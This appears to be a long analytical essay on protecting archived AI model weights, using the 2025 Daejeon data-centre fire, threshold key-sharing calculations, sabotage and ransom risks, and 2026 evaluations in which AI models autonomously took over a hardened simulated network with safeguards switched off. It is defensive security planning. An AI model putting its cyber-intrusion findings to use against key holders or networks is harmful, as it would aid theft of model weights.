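On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in the Daejeon data centre of the National Information Resources Service, which runs many of the government's computer systems. A year later, Kim (김) reported in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* that state auditors had concluded that sparks from work to move batteries started the fire. The auditors found that workers had switched off only one of eight circuit breakers and had not properly insulated the cables they disconnected. Two unlicensed subcontractors did the work, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

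The fire directly damaged 96 systems, including G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents. The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reported that about 858 terabytes were lost and that G-Drive had 125,000 actual users. The ministry judged G-Drive completely lost. A ministry official said it was large-capacity, low-performance storage and, unlike other systems, had no backup.

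That proved too pessimistic for some of the files. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive. In April 2026, two of its officials received an award for recovering five million of the ministry's files in four months with software they had written, according to *‘국정자원 화재 유실자료’ 되살린 공무원들* in the newspaper Segye Ilbo (세계일보). The newspaper did not report where they found the data. Civil servants' documents often leave traces elsewhere, for example as email attachments, but an archived checkpoint probably leaves none.

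The auditors found that only 54 of the centre's 709 systems, or 7.6%, had disaster recovery in place. An earlier count in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* gave 4.3% for servers, and none of the 96 destroyed systems had it. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same server room as the originals, and in some cases the fire destroyed both.

Services took 95 days to return fully to normal. The Korea Times reports that the auditors estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won, including the cost to society, while the centre's own estimate was 59.7 billion won.

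If the government had encrypted G-Drive and given five officials in five cities a share of the key, all five shares would have survived the fire, but the data would still have been destroyed. Old checkpoints are large and rarely used, so developers are tempted to leave them without a backup, as the government did with G-Drive.

Secrecy also hindered fire safety. The data centre had refused a fire inspection because its server rooms were a security zone, and during the fire it asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. It had written an emergency manual for battery fires in 2024, but kept it on one employee's computer and never gave it to the staff. A developer that isolates its archive to prevent theft still needs to allow fire inspections.

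In October 2026 the government announced that it would copy 121 of the Daejeon systems to another centre in real time by mid-2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. It will also run its 76 most important systems with backups at separate centres.

A developer can copy an encrypted checkpoint to other sites with little added risk of theft, because nobody can read the copies without t shares. Suppose the wrapping key has a 3-of-5 threshold with the usual rates. Suppose also that each site has a 2% chance of losing its copy of the file over five years and a 10% chance of letting a thief copy it, and that all these events are independent.

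| Sites with a copy of the encrypted file | Risk of losing the model | Risk of theft from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.0008% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.0015% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.0021% |

The theft risk can't exceed 0.0078%, the chance that an adversary obtains three shares, however many copies the developer makes. With one copy, moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 would cut the risk of losing the model only from 2.1% to 2.0%. Keeping 3-of-5 and adding a second copy would cut it to 0.16%. A third copy would add little because almost all the remaining risk comes from the key, so a better threshold or more frequent checks would then help more.

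### Sabotage

Someone who wants to destroy a model has easier targets than the key shares. A single administrator with permission to delete files may be able to erase every copy of the archive. Keeping copies at three sites helps only if no one person can delete all three. Some storage systems block deletion of a file until a set date, which gives the developer time to notice an attempt.

A saboteur can also change the encrypted file. If the developer uses a cipher with an authentication tag, decryption fails when even one bit has changed, so the developer learns of the damage but can't undo it without an intact copy. The tag doesn't detect changes made to the weights before encryption, so decryption would return the altered model.

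The developer can detect this by calculating a fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the file. Several people should keep the fingerprint, separately from the archive. RAND recommends something similar for security software at level 3, where staff frequently compare the programs in use with a read-only reference copy, and notes that developers could extend the method to protect the integrity of the whole system.

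A thief may copy the weights, destroy the developer's copies and demand a ransom for their return. The developer could at least use the fingerprint to check that the file on offer was the original before deciding whether to pay.

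## Which threshold suits an archived checkpoint?

Suppose a developer retires a model and wants to keep the weights for ten years in an archive that will be the only copy. The developer has found seven shareholders and has to choose the threshold. At the invented rates below, the decision rule gives 4-of-7, but 5-of-7 with yearly checks holds up better if those rates are wrong.

### The copies, the period and the estimates

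The developer's staff first look for every copy of the weights, including research copies, automatic backups and lower-precision versions, because a thief needs no key shares to steal an unencrypted copy that the staff missed. The staff then encrypt the checkpoint under a new data key and store the encrypted file at two sites. Before they wipe the last serving machine, four shareholders decrypt the file and the staff compare it with the original.

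Both rates cover the full ten years. At the end, the developer either renews the archive or has the shareholders destroy their shares.

Each shareholder keeps a smart card in a sealed bag, away from any network.

| Shareholder | Shares | Unavailable in ten years (u) | Compromised in ten years (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | 2 | 8% each | 3% each |
| Bank | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Public records archive | 1 | 2% | 1% |
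| Law firm | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Auditor | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| University | 1 | 5% | 2% |

On average, a share has a 5% chance of being lost and a 2% chance of being stolen. Using these averages for all seven shares slightly overstates the risks of both key loss and key theft. Under 4-of-7, for example, the calculated risk of key loss is 0.019% instead of 0.016%.

Suppose the developer thinks theft would be five to ten times worse than being unable to open the archive when somebody needs it. The chance that anybody will need it is between 20% and 100%. (A developer that has promised to keep the model should use 100%, because losing it breaks the promise even if nobody asks for it.) The cost ratio is then between 5 ÷ 1 = 5 and 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50.

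### Applying the rule

The developer should move from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7 only if the cost ratio exceeds

(0.05³ × 0.95⁴) / (0.02⁴ × 0.98³) = 676.

| Rule | Risk of key theft | Risk of key loss | Best for cost ratios of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 0.026% | 0.0006% | 0.0008 to 0.7 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.00053% | 0.019% | 0.7 to 680 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000065% | 0.38% | 680 to 630,000 |

The whole range from 5 to 50 falls within the 4-of-7 row, so the developer doesn't need a more exact figure for the costs.

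Under 4-of-7, no fault domain may hold more than three shares. The developer holds two shares and five outsiders hold one each, which meets this limit as long as no single country or card maker accounts for more than three.

Second copies and yearly checks change which threshold is best. If every shareholder keeps a second copy somewhere independent, u falls to 0.25% and c rises to 3.96%, and 5-of-7 is best for ratios from 0.007 to 69. If shareholders instead keep single cards, and the developer checks them every year and replaces missing ones, 5-of-7 is best above a ratio of about 9. The checks cut the risk of key loss under 5-of-7 from 0.38% to 0.0046%.

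By then the encrypted file is more likely to be lost than the key. If each site has a 4% chance of losing its copy in ten years, the chance that two sites both lose theirs is 0.16%. A third site would reduce the chance of losing every copy to 0.006%, which helps more than any further work on the key.

### Ten times worse

The developer now repeats the calculation, making one estimate ten times worse each time. Each row has two answers, one for each end of the cost range.

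| What turns out worse | Best rule at the low end | Best rule at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ratio 5 to 50) | 4-of-7 | 4-of-7 |
| c is 20% | 5-of-7 | 6-of-7 |
| u is 50% | 2-of-7 | 3-of-7 |
| Theft costs ten times more (ratio 50 to 500) | 4-of-7 | 4-of-7 |
| Loss costs ten times more (ratio 0.5 to 5) | 3-of-7 | 4-of-7 |

Errors in the costs hardly affect the choice of threshold, but an error in c matters a great deal because the boundary between 4-of-7 and 5-of-7 depends on c⁴. If c is 20%, that boundary drops from 676 to 0.12, so 5-of-7 is best for cost ratios from 0.12 to 9.4, and 6-of-7 is best from 9.4 to about 720.

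An error in c is more worrying than an error in u, because yearly checks would reveal missing cards but not copied ones. Without checks, the two errors are about equally serious, and a 4-of-7 key with u at 50% has an even chance of being lost. But a loss rate of 50% in ten years is about 6.7% a year, so yearly checks of seven cards would find one missing roughly every two years. Replacing those cards cuts the risk from 50% to 0.6%. If c is 20%, every check still succeeds because a copied card works as well as before, and the developer has no warning until somebody uses the key.

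| Design | Theft if c = 2% | Theft if c = 20% | Loss if u = 5% | Loss if u = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7, never checked | 0.00053% | 3.3% | 0.019% | 50% |
| 4-of-7, checked yearly | 0.00053% | 3.3% | 0.00002% | 0.6% |
| 5-of-7, checked yearly | 0.0000065% | 0.47% | 0.0046% | 8.2% |
| 5-of-7, two copies, never checked | 0.00019% | 6.3% | 0.00005% | 24% |

The last row looks excellent at the original rates but is the worst of the four if c is 20%, because the second copies raise c to 36%. The third row protects slightly less against loss but is about seven times safer than 4-of-7 if the developer has badly underestimated theft. If the cards also go missing far more often than expected, the developer will notice in the first few checks and can issue new shares with a lower threshold.

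The developer can also limit the damage from a high c by splitting the same key into new shares every year and destroying the old cards. A thief must then collect four shares from the same year, though this doesn't help against an intruder who takes four in one week. If c is 20% over ten years, or about 2.2% a year, yearly replacement cuts the theft risk under 4-of-7 from 3.3% to about 0.008%. If each replacement requires assembling the key, with the 0.01% chance of a leak assumed earlier, ten replacements add 0.1 percentage points, and the overall reduction is about thirtyfold.

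### An event that reaches every share

If there is also a 0.1% chance that one event disables all seven shares, such as a fault in the program that split the key, the risk of key loss under unchecked 4-of-7 rises from 0.019% to 0.12%. Under 5-of-7 with second copies, it rises from 0.00005% to 0.10%. The risk under unchecked 4-of-7 is then less than a fifth higher than under 5-of-7 with second copies, instead of several hundred times as high.

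The choice of threshold still holds because the boundaries at 0.7 and 680 barely change, and the warning about c still holds too. But the claim that copies or extra checks make loss vanishingly unlikely does not. Opening the archive from its shares before the last serving machine is gone would catch a fault in the splitting program, and that test is more useful than the second copies.

A 0.1% chance of an event that exposes all seven shares is worse, because it raises the theft risk under 4-of-7 to about 190 times what it would be if shares were exposed independently. If theft is 50 times as harmful as losing the key, this adds as much expected harm as a 5% chance of loss. The most likely such event is probably a compromised computer at the moment of splitting, so the developer should split the key on one that has never been on a network.

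### How likely are attackers to get a share?

Nobody has measured c for either kind of storage, but there is a good deal of evidence from 2026 about machines on a network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

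The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the company's research division, which would let an intruder copy any share file stored there. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, attacking seven shareholders would cost less than $1,200, which is very little compared with the value of a model.

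Progress has also been faster than specialists expected. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended AISI network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the hardened network. If AISI could be wrong about its own test within a year, a developer's estimate of c for ten years could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

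Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic will not keep such abilities from thieves for ten years. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, though AISI could not tell whether they would match the latest jumps as quickly. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. In that case, attackers would have them for about nine of the archive's ten years.

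There are good reasons not to put c near 100%. The simulated company had no security team to respond to alarms, its Windows machines lacked one standard protection, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI intended. Haigh cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. GPT-6 Astra did less well outside the simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved none of the elite challenges and 39% of the hard ones, against 17% of the hard ones for GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank with staff watching its network around the clock is a harder target than the simulated company, and its staff can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

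Even so, 20% in ten years is only about 2.2% a year. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already compromise some British company networks on their own. 20% may well be too low for a key share on an ordinary office computer.

The tests are much less informative about a card in a safe, because all of them began with the model on or next to the target network. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. None of these reaches a sealed card directly, but a convincing phishing message can lead its holder to load it for an unscheduled check. Shareholders should therefore confirm every request through a second channel.

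Attackers may also target offline shares more as networks change. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects the advantage to shift to areas such as insiders and operations that combine hacking with physical access if attackers and defenders have comparable tools. The 2% for offline cards is therefore an assumption too, and testing AI models will not show whether it is right.

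Connected shares are also likely to be captured together, since one attacker can run the same model against every shareholder at once. The next table assumes a 20% chance that an attacker captures all the connected shares in one campaign, and an independent 2% chance of capture for each offline share.

| Connected shares out of seven | Risk of key theft, 4-of-7 | Risk of key theft, 5-of-7 |
|---|---|---|
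| 0 | 0.00053% | 0.0000065% |
| 2 | 0.077% | 0.0016% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.047% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 20% | 20% |

Once the connected shares reach the threshold, the offline ones add no protection. The placement rule therefore limits internet-connected shares as it limits shares in one building or with one employer, to three under 4-of-7 and two under 5-of-7. An archive has little reason to allow any connected shares. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's advice after the test includes removing internet access from systems that don't need it, and shareholders who use a card once a year don't need it.

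### Three designs for the same archive

The first design is 3-of-5, with the shares held by five of the developer's own employees. The other two designs give the developer two shares and the five outside institutions one each. One is 4-of-7 with one card per share, and the other is 5-of-7 with two copies of each share. The figures use the rates from the list of shareholders, which are 8% and 3% for the employees in the first design.

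| | 3-of-5 in one company | 4-of-7 across institutions | 5-of-7 with second copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, independent shares | 0.026% | 0.00053% | 0.00019% |
| Loss, independent shares | 0.45% | 0.019% | 0.00005% |
| Who can steal | Any three employees | The developer and two outsiders, or four outsiders | The developer and three outsiders, or all five outsiders |
| Who can block | Any three employees | The developer and two outsiders, or four outsiders | The developer and one outsider, or three outsiders |

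The single-company design is the cheapest and quickest to use, but its true theft risk is probably far above 0.026%, since one executive may be able to order three employees to hand over their cards. The company can also withhold evidence in the archive on its own by claiming it is unrecoverable. It would need one outsider's help to do that under 5-of-7, and two outsiders' help under 4-of-7.

After a bankruptcy the designs differ even more. A court usually appoints an administrator to run the company and sell its assets, including the encrypted file. Under the first design, the administrator needs working cards from three of five former employees. If the chance of getting each card is even, the attempt fails half the time. If it succeeds, no outsider has a say in who buys the weights.

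Suppose the developer's two shares disappear under the other designs. With 4-of-7, any four of the five outsiders can still restore the key, and the chance of failure is 2.3%. With 5-of-7, all five must take part, so any one of them can block recovery. The chance that at least one has lost both copies is 1.2%, rising to 23% if the second copies turn out to be unusable. IANA uses a 5-of-7 rule for the recovery shares of the internet's root key, and it requires a written recovery procedure for when two shares are permanently lost and no spare remains.

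A developer that prefers 5-of-7 without second copies can reduce this danger by keeping only one share and giving the other to a sixth institution. If the developer went bankrupt, any five of the six outside institutions could then recover the key, and the chance of failure would fall from 23% to 3.3%.

The outsiders also need instructions that outlast the company. Their contracts should specify whose request they must obey (the administrator's, a buyer's or a court's) and what happens if two of these disagree. The developer should pay their fees and ten years of storage in advance, since a storage company may delete the encrypted file if payments stop. The developer could also leave a copy of the file with the records archive, which can't read it because it has only one share.

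### A separate key for a model in daily use

A model that still serves customers needs its own data key and wrapping key, because its machines have to decrypt the weights whenever they restart. If each of the seven archive shareholders had a 30% chance of being unreachable at short notice, a 4-of-7 restart would fail 13% of the time. Shareholders would also have to take their cards out of their safes for each attempt.

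Five on-call engineers could hold the shares of the service key instead. At u = 30% for a given restart and c = 2%, 3-of-5 is best for cost ratios from about 35 to 4,000, and 2-of-5 is better below 35. If theft is 10,000 times worse than one failed restart and the model restarts ten times during its service, the ratio is 10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000, so 3-of-5 is best. With 500 restarts the ratio is 20, so 2-of-5 is best. In practice a hardware module would handle routine restarts, and the engineers would be needed only when it failed.

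The service key can also have an emergency override. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), from PTI, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the internet's root key, covers what to do if the officers who activate the key can't attend in time. Staff film themselves drilling open the safe deposit boxes that hold the necessary materials. This is reasonable for a service that must not stop. An archive can wait months for the people who hold its key shares, so it doesn't need an override that a thief could also use.

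If the engineers lose too many of their key shares, staff can re-encrypt the running copy of the model under new keys the same day. If the hardware never releases the weights, staff would instead have to ask the people who hold the archive's key shares to open the archive. The developer should therefore create the archive when it releases the model, not when it retires the model.

If one wrapping key protected both the service file and the archived file, a thief who took it from a connected system could open both. With the engineers' shares on connected machines and c at 20%, a thief would have a 5.8% chance of collecting three of five, even if the machines were compromised independently. When the developer retires the model, it should destroy the service key and all its shares as well as the files, because a thief with the key could open any backup of the service file that staff had forgotten.
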